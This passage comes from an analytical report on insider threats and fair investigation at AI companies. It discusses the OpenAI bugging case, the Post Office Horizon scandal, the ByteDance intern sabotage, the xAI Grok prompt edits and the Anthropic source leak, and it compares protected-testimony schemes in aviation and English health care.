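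Delaney and colleagues propose that companies assess insiders by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities that the internal model adds to an insider's own. Opportunity includes the number of people with each level of access. For motive, a company would report on its vetting of staff and its record of security violations. These are weak indicators of motive, since most people who violate a security rule presumably have no wish to steal a model. They also recommend that companies send this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could guide a malicious insider. That is sensible, but it makes it hard for honest employees to find out how their employer decides whom to suspect.

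Both reports are about deliberate attacks, so their idea of the insider threat is narrower than CISA's. They give good reasons to prepare for such attacks but little evidence of how often employees commit them.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Forlini (2026) reports in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that a security team found it during a routine sweep. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Nine days after the discovery, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July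 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. Prosecutors allege that he installed the device on about 28 September. According to the Department of Justice, cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, describes other alleged evidence. Alfozan is said to have used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. Someone also allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife, which shared several identifiers with his own, to ask about installing a recorder and listening to it remotely. After the arrest, company officials reportedly found an identical device in one of his bags.

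OpenAI used its own AI models to study the device and trace its origin, then referred the matter to the FBI. It seems to have kept the discovery quiet in the meantime. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* includes a surveillance image, dated 5 October, of a man looking behind the television, whom the caption identifies as Alfozan. If the date is right, he came back five days after OpenAI had found the device, and investigators would not have obtained the image if OpenAI had published a postmortem on 1 October.

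A covert inquiry made more sense here than it would after the 3 a.m. prompt edit. Someone had wrapped an encrypted recorder in toilet paper and hidden it behind a television, so OpenAI knew from the start that the act was deliberate and had to find out who was responsible. In the prompt case, the company knows who made the edit but not why.

The recorder's purpose remains disputed. When the Department of Justice announced the arrest, FBI director Kash Patel said Alfozan had allegedly hidden the recorder to capture conversations about "super intelligence technology". Craig Missakian, the US attorney, spoke of people who "seek to steal our technology". But the only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI had found no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, and Forlini reports that neither the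 company nor the FBI had found evidence that he leaked anything.

Prosecutors alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, as ABC News reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He had a one-way ticket for 12 October. His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest, and prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had paid for their flight. The defence answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a paternity leave of about two months, and that he had an interview for US citizenship the following month. Both accounts could be true, and the tickets do little to settle whether he was a spy.

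Magistrate judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November he allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case did not, for the moment, involve a "spy story", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Tse's remark concerned bail and does not clear Alfozan of planting the device, and prosecutors could still bring further charges.

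The trial will begin on 20 January 2027. At a hearing in November, the judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). Evidence can stay restricted to a few people long after the reason for secrecy has gone.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who say AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case only partly supports this, because Alfozan was already not allowed in the room, and the door may have failed to enforce that rule. One of his lawyers complained that the public was paying too much attention to Alfozan's national origin. Colleagues from Saudi Arabia, or from other countries that worry American officials, might reasonably wonder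 whether an alert about them would look more suspicious than one about somebody else.

### Horizon: prosecuting people for software faults

The British Post Office spent years investigating people for false losses caused by errors in its own software. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the Fujitsu company ICL. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed managers of most branches, began to see shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office demanded that they cover the shortfalls and often suspected theft. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

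After 555 sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found in 2019 that errors in Horizon had repeatedly created false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more. Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

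The investigators helped keep the faults hidden by treating each shortfall as a question about one person's honesty. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing £36,000, even though its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. Her case then looked like another instance of a sub-postmaster's dishonesty, so nobody had to find the error in the software.

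Being under suspicion also led some suspects to create evidence against themselves. Sub-postmasters had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could go on trading. Some who could not find the missing money entered false figures to keep the branch open, and investigators treated this as proof of guilt. An engineer who expects to be accused may likewise delete an embarrassing message and so look like a saboteur.

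Secrecy kept the victims from comparing their experiences. Many recall the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having such problems. In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss an error that had affected dozens of branches. Their notes listed the possible effect on current court cases as one of the risks of telling branches. A programmer would have wanted every affected branch to hear about the error at once, but the Post Office was the prosecutor as well as the system's operator, which gave it a reason to keep the error quiet.

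Few AI companies could go as wrong as the Post Office, which ran its own prosecutions and had a large commercial stake in defending Horizon. But an AI company could easily make the Post Office's first mistake, which was to trust the record more than the person. English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a manager reading an audit log is likely to presume the same. Before confronting anyone, investigators could ask an engineer from outside the inquiry whether the system could have produced the entry by itself, and whether other accounts show similar entries. If the Post Office had made these checks honestly, it would have found the other affected branches.

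### What monitoring does to the people watched

An insider threat programme also affects staff whom nobody accuses, because it depends on watching everyone. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them admitted to taking more unapproved breaks, ignoring more instructions and stealing more office equipment. Employers may simply watch unruly workers more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which about 200 other employees carried out tasks with an opportunity to cheat. The half who believed they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

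The researchers think that people who feel watched rely on the watcher to keep them honest. Participants who felt that the organisation treated them fairly reacted less badly. However, a short task for a researcher is very different from a career at an AI company, and people risk very little by cheating on it.

Evidence from real workplaces can point the other way. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The companies introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting for it. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. The study has a stronger design than the survey and a more realistic setting than the experiment.

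The two sets of results are compatible. The restaurant software looked for particular kinds of theft, which waiters could stop committing. Employees under general surveillance learn only that their employer distrusts them. An AI company might therefore expect an alert on the copying of model weights to work better than software that reads everybody's messages. None of these researchers measured whether monitored employees are less willing to admit mistakes, the question that matters most to a learning investigation.

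Openness seems to reduce the damage that monitoring does. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. An employer can be fairly transparent without revealing a particular inquiry if it announces in advance which records it keeps, who may read them and on what grounds. Managers investigating leaks to the press may be tempted to read far more than they announced.

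### Rewarding loyalty instead of only detecting disloyalty

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon came to think that insider threat programmes relied too heavily on restriction and surveillance. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Andrew Moore and colleagues, argues that employers should also give staff reasons to act in the organisation's interest. It considers three: involvement in their jobs, good relations with colleagues, and the feeling that the organisation values and supports them.

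To test the idea, they examined past insider incidents and ran a small survey of organisations interested in insider threats. Organisations whose employees seemed to feel better supported reported less deliberate misconduct, and support appeared to matter more than the other two factors. The researchers described the work as exploratory. The result is uncertain because the survey covered so few organisations, and it is only a correlation, since frequent misconduct may itself make an employer less supportive. Respondents were also judging how staff felt, so those who thought well of their employer might have rated both support and conduct too favourably.

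It is still plausible that positive incentives help with employees who turn against a company because of a grievance. Fair treatment during an inquiry is one such incentive, since an engineer who was wrongly suspected and never got an apology has a grievance that the security team created. Positive incentives will do much less against somebody who joined the company to steal from it. Carnegie Mellon later added them to the recommendations in its *Common Sense Guide*.

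## Intent: telling sabotage, rule-breaking and honest mistakes apart

An employer that wants to excuse honest mistakes and still catch saboteurs has to find out what people meant to do. Companies often describe incidents without making this clear. In May 2025, for instance, xAI reported an "unauthorized modification", which could have been the work of a saboteur, an engineer in a hurry or an outsider with a stolen password.

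The phrase combines four questions: who acted, whether they broke a rule, whether they meant to do what they did, and whether they meant harm. An engineer who pastes the wrong file into the live prompt has broken the review rule without meaning to change anything. Another may rewrite the prompt on purpose, hoping to make the chatbot more accurate, but cause unintended harm. A saboteur might follow the review rule by submitting a harmful change in the normal way and relying on a tired colleague to approve it.

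### What investigators can learn without asking anyone

| Question | Evidence in records | What usually needs testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Account, device, network address | Whether someone else, or an AI tool, was using the account |
| Did they break a rule? | The written rule and the missing approval | Whether people knew the rule, could follow it and normally did |
| Did they mean the act? | The exact command and the ones before it | Whether they thought they were working on a test system |
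| Did they mean harm? | Repetition, concealment, choice of target | What they hoped would happen |

Records can help with all four questions, though they are most useful for finding out who acted and least useful for finding out whether that person meant harm. If the engineer in the 3 a.m. case had sent the last forty prompt edits through review, they could hardly claim not to know about the review process. If they had spent the previous hour working on a test copy of the chatbot and then typed the same command into the live one, they may have been in the wrong window.

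A criminal case in Beijing had unusually good records. The Chinese technology news report *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (IT之家, 2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a department that made short AI dramas. His company moved the department's files to a new group of servers and told the staff that they could no longer use the old one. Wang and the others all replied "received". In September 2024 he logged in to the old servers with his earlier password and looked for his department's folder, which was gone. He opened the AI games department's folder instead and began to list its contents, but gave up when the system was slow to respond. He then entered a command to delete everything in the folder, and went home.

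The command ran for more than 17 hours before the company's IT staff traced it to Wang's computer. It affected about 89 terabytes of data, including models and their training data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

Wang's reply to the notice is strong evidence that he knew the rule, and nobody types such a command by accident. His purpose is less obvious, because he had abandoned the listing and could have argued that he thought the folder held leftover files on a server that nobody needed. That would be a poor excuse, since the folder belonged to another department. IT之家 reports neither his defence nor the court's reasoning about intent. The company also had a process gap, because the password should have stopped working when the permission ended.

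Purpose can remain unproven even after a full criminal investigation. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco upheld the verdict that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen the company's AI trade secrets, but overturned his convictions for economic espionage, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. A company's security team has far fewer powers than federal prosecutors, so it should expect the same uncertainty quite often.

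### How much a deleted log should count

Investigators who cannot establish intent directly have to infer it from signs such as concealment. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one such sign should change their judgment.

Suppose that staff have bypassed review 1,000 times, and that 5 of these changes were malicious. If investigators know only that someone bypassed review, the probability of malice is 0.5%. Now suppose they find that the logs for the change are gone. Saboteurs delete logs in 60% of malicious cases. Logs also disappear in 1% of innocent cases, perhaps because a clean-up program ran or an engineer needed the disk space. Among the 1,000 changes there will be 3 malicious ones with missing logs (60% of 5) and about 10 innocent ones (1% of 995, or 9.95). The probability of malice is therefore:

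3 / (3 + 9.95) ≈ 23%

The missing logs make malice about 46 times as likely as before, but the engineer is still probably innocent. A manager who reasons that innocent people don't delete logs overlooks how far innocent people outnumber malicious ones.

When logs are missing, the probability of malice depends heavily on how often logs disappear for innocent reasons, which many companies have probably never measured. If it happens in 5% of innocent cases, the probability falls to about 6%. If it happens in only 0.1%, the probability rises to 75%. Investigators should therefore ask the people who run the logging system how often this happens before drawing any conclusion about the engineer. Intact logs don't clear anyone, because 2 of the 5 saboteurs in this example leave them alone, but they do lower the probability of malice from 0.5% to about 0.2%.

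Even a false explanation can help investigators estimate the probability of malice. Suppose they ask everyone whose logs are missing for an explanation, and other records contradict the explanations of half the saboteurs and 5% of the innocent staff. The contradicted explanations then include about 1.5 malicious cases and 0.5 innocent ones, so the probability of malice among them is 75%. But innocent people also lie when they are afraid, as some British sub-postmasters did. If fear raises the share of innocent staff who give a false explanation from 5% to 20%, the probability falls to 43%. Frightening staff therefore makes a false explanation weaker evidence of malice, which is a reason for just culture that security teams might accept.

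The calculation assumes that a missing log and a false explanation are unrelated among innocent staff, but someone who deleted a log by accident may be embarrassed and lie about it. Nobody has published the true rates for AI companies. How high the probability must be before a company treats someone as a suspect is a separate question, because it also depends on the harm a wrong decision in either direction would do.

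### ByteDance: an admitted act of disputed size

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, and two months later it announced that he had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a model, as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company said that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. In an internal disciplinary notice in November, ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code because he was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources, which at an AI company largely means computing power.

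ByteDance reported him to his university and to two industry associations concerned with fraud and professional ethics. It then sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. An insider quoted in that article said the company sued because of his repeated denials. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology column, gives a fuller account from inside the company, in which ByteDance had at first left further discipline to the university, but the intern blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him.

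The intern, Tian Keyu, now runs his own AI company and no longer denies interfering. A Beijing court ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected its claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeits his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian calls the award fair and says it equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

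A court may reject a claim for damages because the company failed to prove its losses, and this judgment is unpublished, so the ruling does not establish that the judges thought the interference was minor. TechNode reported in 2024 that ByteDance might also pursue criminal charges if the evidence showed intentional damage, but the case has so far been civil.

Tian gave his side at length in an October 2026 podcast, which 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares with the other accounts. He says that a new intern, whom he calls A, had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader heard complaints but did not solve the problem. One evening a colleague told Tian there was no point in starting any jobs, because A would only stop them. Tian had ChatGPT write a program that could stall or stop A's work, and used it about five times in about ten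 days. He calls this a kind of rough justice and admits that it was wrong. He described it to Bloomberg as a "vigilante act".

Even on Tian's own account, Reason's tree points to sabotage, because he meant to stop A's programs and knew that this would set back A's experiments. This classification does not depend on whether he wanted to help quieter colleagues, as he may well have, or wanted more computing power for his own project, as ByteDance's notice suggests. A good motive does affect how severely sabotage should be punished.

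The extent of the interference is disputed. ByteDance's notice dates it to June and July 2024. Less than 13 hours after the podcast came out, a statement appeared online with the names of five former colleagues, who dated the interference from March to July. They accuse Tian of altering training code that the whole team shared, so that two research projects, including a large video project called Goku, kept failing in ways that looked random. For a month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training day and night. Tian insists he never touched anyone's work except A's. No court has confirmed the wider allegations.

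If the statement is accurate, the failed search for a fault was a learning investigation that included the saboteur. The team debugged openly and invited everyone concerned, including Tian, who allegedly followed the discussion and adjusted his changes to whatever his colleagues were checking. The team had no reason to restrict the meetings, because large training runs often fail without sabotage, and a team that suspected sabotage at each failure would get little done.

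The team's account of how it caught Tian begins on 30 July, when someone noticed altered code on one machine. The login history listed only the machine's owner and Tian, which was good evidence about who might have acted but not about why. Tian reportedly said that he had wanted to study the code. This could have been true, and nobody had direct evidence against it, so the team let the matter rest for the day. On 31 July a colleague found many scripts in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training. The staff stopped their other work and compared the scripts with the failures of previous months. The scripts were harder to explain innocently than the login, and a match between them and those failures would be harder still.

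Testimony has been less reliable. In 2024 a screenshot circulated in which Tian supposedly wrote that he had already left ByteDance and that someone else had altered the code and blamed him. In the podcast he said that he had never blamed anyone else or denied what he did. He also says that he explained everything and apologised at a large online meeting in late July 2024. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a critical essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), remarks that his story becomes a little more respectable each time he tells it. The screenshot may not be genuine, but the reports from 2024 also mention repeated denials.

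Tian's accusers have interests of their own. They lost months of work, and their statement, which warned investors to check his record, came a few days after the news that his company had raised nearly $30 million. 凤凰网科技 found that two of the three signatories it looked into are joint first authors on Goku, so those two were at least in a position to know. ByteDance had reason to tell the public that the damage was small and the court that it was large. Its code history and login records could settle most of the dispute about dates and targets, but the company has not released them.

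ByteDance's published response dealt almost entirely with the intern. The reports mention no fixes to the shared system he could allegedly alter or to the way the team divided its computing power. 凤凰网科技 sensibly concludes that a team with shared code needs access limits and audits, and cannot rely on trust. If Tian's account of A is true, dismissing Tian also did nothing about another intern who was shutting down colleagues' work or the leader who let it continue.

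### xAI: one explained edit and one unexplained edit

The February 2025 change to Grok's prompt looks at first like a clear case of rule-breaking. The employee added the line about Musk and Trump on purpose and, according to cofounder Babuschkin, meant well. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The company announced no punishment, although the public remark that the employee had not absorbed its culture was itself a mild one.

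It is less clear that the employee broke a rule. Babuschkin complained that they had not asked for confirmation, but did not say that xAI required it. In May the company referred to an existing code review process for prompt changes, but it may have introduced this after February. If there was no such rule, the employee cannot have knowingly broken one, and a reviewer would apply the substitution test by asking whether another new employee with the same access and training might have made the same edit. Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had not absorbed the company's culture suggests that they might, because it implies that xAI had not yet taught it to them. A just-culture reviewer would probably call the edit an honest mistake or an ill-judged shortcut and look hard at how xAI introduced new staff to the job.

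The only source for all of this is Babuschkin, an executive whose company had been embarrassed. He had presumably asked the employee or read their messages. But an executive in that position would rather blame a well-meaning newcomer than admit that the company wanted the line in the prompt, and the public has heard nothing from the employee.

xAI released much less information about the May incident. Besides the time of the edit and the missing approval, it mainly disclosed that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies and values. The person almost certainly made the edit on purpose, because an instruction like that is hard to write by accident. xAI did not name the person, give a motive or explain how they got around the review.

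Several explanations fit these facts. The person may have wanted to embarrass xAI. They may have believed that Grok was giving wrong answers about South Africa and corrected them without waiting for a reviewer, which would be reckless if they understood how many people would see the result. There may have been no reviewer available at that hour. The person may also have been senior enough to think that the review did not apply to them, in which case "unauthorized" would not mean what it means for a junior engineer. The political content makes an ordinary slip unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a saboteur from someone acting out of conviction, since both would have written much the same thing.

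No one outside xAI can therefore tell whether the May edit was sabotage, rule-breaking or an honest mistake. The company said it had investigated thoroughly, so it probably knows. It had good reason to withhold the person's name, since they could have faced harassment. But it could have told the public whether it thought the person meant harm and whether a reviewer had been available, without identifying anyone.

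xAI described the incident as one person's violation, yet the remedies it announced were changes to its processes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could check every change. It would add measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These are sensible repairs, and a blameless postmortem might have recommended the same ones. They also come close to an admission that the earlier check was easy to get around. Had xAI introduced an effective barrier after February, the May edit would have been much harder to make.

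### Anthropic: an error that nobody had to own

The leak of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 is the easiest of the four cases to classify, if the company's account is true. Someone at Anthropic meant to publish a release but included the source code by accident. The release itself was authorised and the company reported no broken rule, so the leak was not an unauthorised change in the usual sense.

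Under Reason's tree, such a case goes to the substitution test, which the employee probably passes. A careful colleague could easily have made the same mistake, because people who repeat a manual deployment step like the one Cherny described will eventually get it wrong. Cherny pointed to more automation as the remedy. Anthropic did not identify the employee.

The conclusion that the leak was an honest error is supported by Cherny's description of the manual step. His remark that it is "never an individual's fault" was a statement of principle, and he would presumably have said the same if investigators had known nothing about the person's intentions, so it isn't evidence of honest error. A saboteur could have left the file in the release on purpose and called it an accident. Nothing published about the leak suggests this, though, and an employee who wanted to hand the code to a competitor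 would have had quieter ways of doing it.

### Repairs that work whatever the motive

| | ByteDance, 2024 | xAI, February 2025 | xAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Tian, by his own admission | An unnamed employee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Broke a rule? | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by avoiding review | None reported |
| Meant the act? | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | No, according to the company |
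| Meant harm? | Yes, to one colleague's work; the rest is disputed | No, according to the company | Unknown | No, according to the company |
| Treatment of the person | Dismissal and a lawsuit | Public criticism | Not disclosed | No blame |
| Announced repair | None reported | Removal of the line | Tighter review, public prompts, constant monitoring | More automation |
| Likely class | Sabotage | Honest error or rule-breaking | Cannot be classified | Honest error |

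The two companies that announced lasting repairs, xAI in May and Anthropic, could choose them without knowing anyone's motive. A prompt tool that blocks unreviewed edits stops both a saboteur and a hurried engineer, and an automated release step gives both one fewer opportunity to cause harm. This is a strong practical reason to make such repairs at once, while intent is still in question. ByteDance could have restricted access to its shared training code in the same week that it questioned Tian, and perhaps it did so without announcing it.

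Mandatory review of prompt changes protects only the route that someone has already used. If the person who edited Grok's prompt in May simply didn't want to wait for a reviewer, this fixes most of the problem. If they wanted to damage the company and are still employed there, they may also have access to training data or model weights, and xAI would need to check everything else they have changed.

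## Protected testimony: what staff can say without it being used against them

Investigators usually need people to explain their own actions, but someone who risks dismissal, a lawsuit or prison has good reason to keep quiet. Employers and governments try to get people to talk by offering protected testimony. The term covers four different promises, and staff who confuse them can end up saying things that are used against them.

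Anonymity means that nobody who could act on a statement knows who made it. Confidentiality means that the listener knows the speaker's name but must not pass on the name or the statement. Immunity from discipline means that an employer or regulator won't punish a person for what they did, even if it knows what that was. Inadmissibility means that a statement can't be used as evidence in court, even if it is already public.

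Staff who are given one of these promises are not automatically given the others. An employer can dismiss an engineer over a statement that no court would admit, and a prosecutor can still charge an engineer whose employer has forgiven everything. Aviation and health care have working examples of all four kinds of promise, each with exceptions.

### NASA's reporting scheme

American pilots, mechanics and controllers can report safety problems to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. The FAA started the programme in 1975 and soon gave NASA the job of receiving the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to a third party.

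Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts can use it to contact the reporter with questions, and then they stamp the strip with the time, send it back and keep no copy. They also delete anything else in the report that might identify someone. The report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. According to the FAA, there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

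The returned strip also serves as a receipt. Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace and reports it to NASA, and a controller separately tells the FAA. The FAA can't use the NASA report, but it can act on what the controller said. If the pilot produces the strip, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence.

This waiver applies only if the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The finding stays on record even when the penalty is waived, so a pilot who uses the waiver may be unable to use it again for five years.

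NASA does not even keep reports of crimes and accidents confidential. It forwards them with the names left in, sending reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA advises people not to send it either kind of report, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes.

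An AI company would need to change these rules before adopting them. The FAA's policy excludes deliberate violations from the waiver, so it would not protect the engineer who deliberately changed the prompt at 3 a.m., even if the engineer only wanted to stop users complaining. A company that wants to hear about well-meant shortcuts would have to limit the exclusion to people who intended harm.

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee from the airline, the regulator and usually the union decides which reports to accept, and the regulator agrees in advance to treat people more leniently if their reports qualify. Tyler Conklin, a lawyer at Adams & Reese, explains that this is not blanket immunity. It is still more protection than an employer could offer alone, and an AI company that wanted something similar would need a government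 agency willing to sign an agreement.

### Accident records and accident reports

After an air crash, investigators take statements from crews, mechanics and controllers. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air accident investigations, bars states from releasing these statements or cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than accident investigation. A state may make an exception if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. EU Regulation 996/2010 has a similar rule and balancing test, and also protects records that would reveal who gave evidence.

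Both promises of confidentiality leave the witness somewhat uncertain. The mechanic talks to investigators in the week after the crash, but a judge may weigh the benefits of disclosure years later, when public feeling about the crash may be very different.

American law instead bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. This helps keep the agency out of disputes about money, but it protects witnesses much less. Courts do admit the factual reports of individual investigators, as opposed to the board's own conclusions, and the rule covers only civil suits for damages. The NTSB also publishes much of its evidence, often including interview transcripts, so a mechanic's employer can read what the mechanic said.

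### The "safe space" in English health care

Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, an investigator from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) may require anyone to attend and answer questions. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and so is knowingly giving false information. People need not answer a question if the answer might incriminate them.

In return, investigators must keep what they hear confidential, and they commit an offence if they knowingly leak it. Their reports may not assign blame, and may name someone involved only with that person's consent. The reports are inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and proceedings before professional regulators, unless the High Court orders otherwise. *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published in the journal of the MDU, an organisation that defends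 doctors, describes this protection as essential if doctors are to talk to investigators without fear.

HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions to confidentiality. Investigators may disclose material to address a serious and continuing safety risk, when an investigation requires it, or to help investigate or prosecute an offence, and the High Court can order disclosure. *Tackling health inequity*, published by HSSIB's predecessor, HSIB, says that "offence" here means one under the 2022 Act itself, such as misleading investigators. A nurse who admits to some other crime therefore has more protection than a pilot who admits one to NASA. But the Act gives the nurse no immunity from discipline, and a hospital can still dismiss them on evidence it collects itself.

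Investigators with other purposes dislike the arrangement. In *Health and Care Bill* (2022), PHSO, the ombudsman that handles complaints about the health service, objected that it would need the High Court's permission to see the protected evidence, a restriction it had not faced in its 55 years. The objection has some force, since a patient who complains to the ombudsman may want to know what staff told HSSIB. The government had planned to give coroners access, but doctors' representatives campaigned against this, and coroners are not among HSSIB's exceptions.

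Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* explains that the safe space also excludes maternity investigations, of which there were about 1,000 a year. Investigators write the maternity reports for the hospital and the family.

Statutory protection ends if the statute is repealed. The government had planned to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Staff would then have had to confide in their own hospital's regulator. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

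| Protection | Effect | Working example | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody can connect the statement with the speaker | NASA reports, once the strip has gone back | Crimes and accidents |
| Confidentiality | The listener may not pass the statement on | HSSIB's safe space; air accident records | A court or authority can order disclosure; at HSSIB, also serious continuing risks |
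| Immunity from discipline | No penalty for the act | The FAA's waiver | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, late reports, recent violations |
| Inadmissibility | A court may not hear it as evidence | NTSB and HSSIB reports | Investigators' factual reports (NTSB); High Court order (HSSIB) |

### What a private company can promise

A company decides whom it disciplines, so immunity from discipline is the easiest protection for it to offer. It should put the promise in writing, because an engineer who relied on a manager's spoken assurance will struggle to prove it later.

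Anonymity could help an engineer report that nobody waits for review at night, but it does little for a colleague whose name is already in the log. The NASA analysts who handle aviation safety reports are not allowed to work for the FAA or an airline, and an AI company could similarly pay an outside organisation to take reports and remove the names. On a team of six, though, the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

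Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. The company can restrict who reads the interview notes, but a court can order it to hand them over. The company may also have to report the incident to the authorities, under deadlines that Sidhu and colleagues set out. The EU's AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 3 a.m. edit would probably not be reportable under either law unless it seriously hurt someone. If it did, the company would have to describe the incident to the authorities, and it might know the cause only from the engineer's account.

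No company can make a statement inadmissible, because courts and legislatures decide what counts as evidence. Managers may be sincere when they say that "nothing will happen to you", but their promise binds only the company. If a prosecutor thinks an engineer's edit was a crime, they can charge the engineer and call the company's investigator to testify about what the engineer admitted. A user who suffered harm can sue and demand the company's documents.

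Government employees in the United States have somewhat more protection. If a public employer forces someone to answer by threatening dismissal, prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against that person. The rule comes from the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which restrains the government and so does not normally apply to private employers. An AI company can usually tell an engineer to talk or be fired, and a prosecutor can use what the engineer says.

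### Legal privilege and whom it protects

A company can keep some interviews from outsiders by having its lawyers conduct them. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from legal proceedings confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

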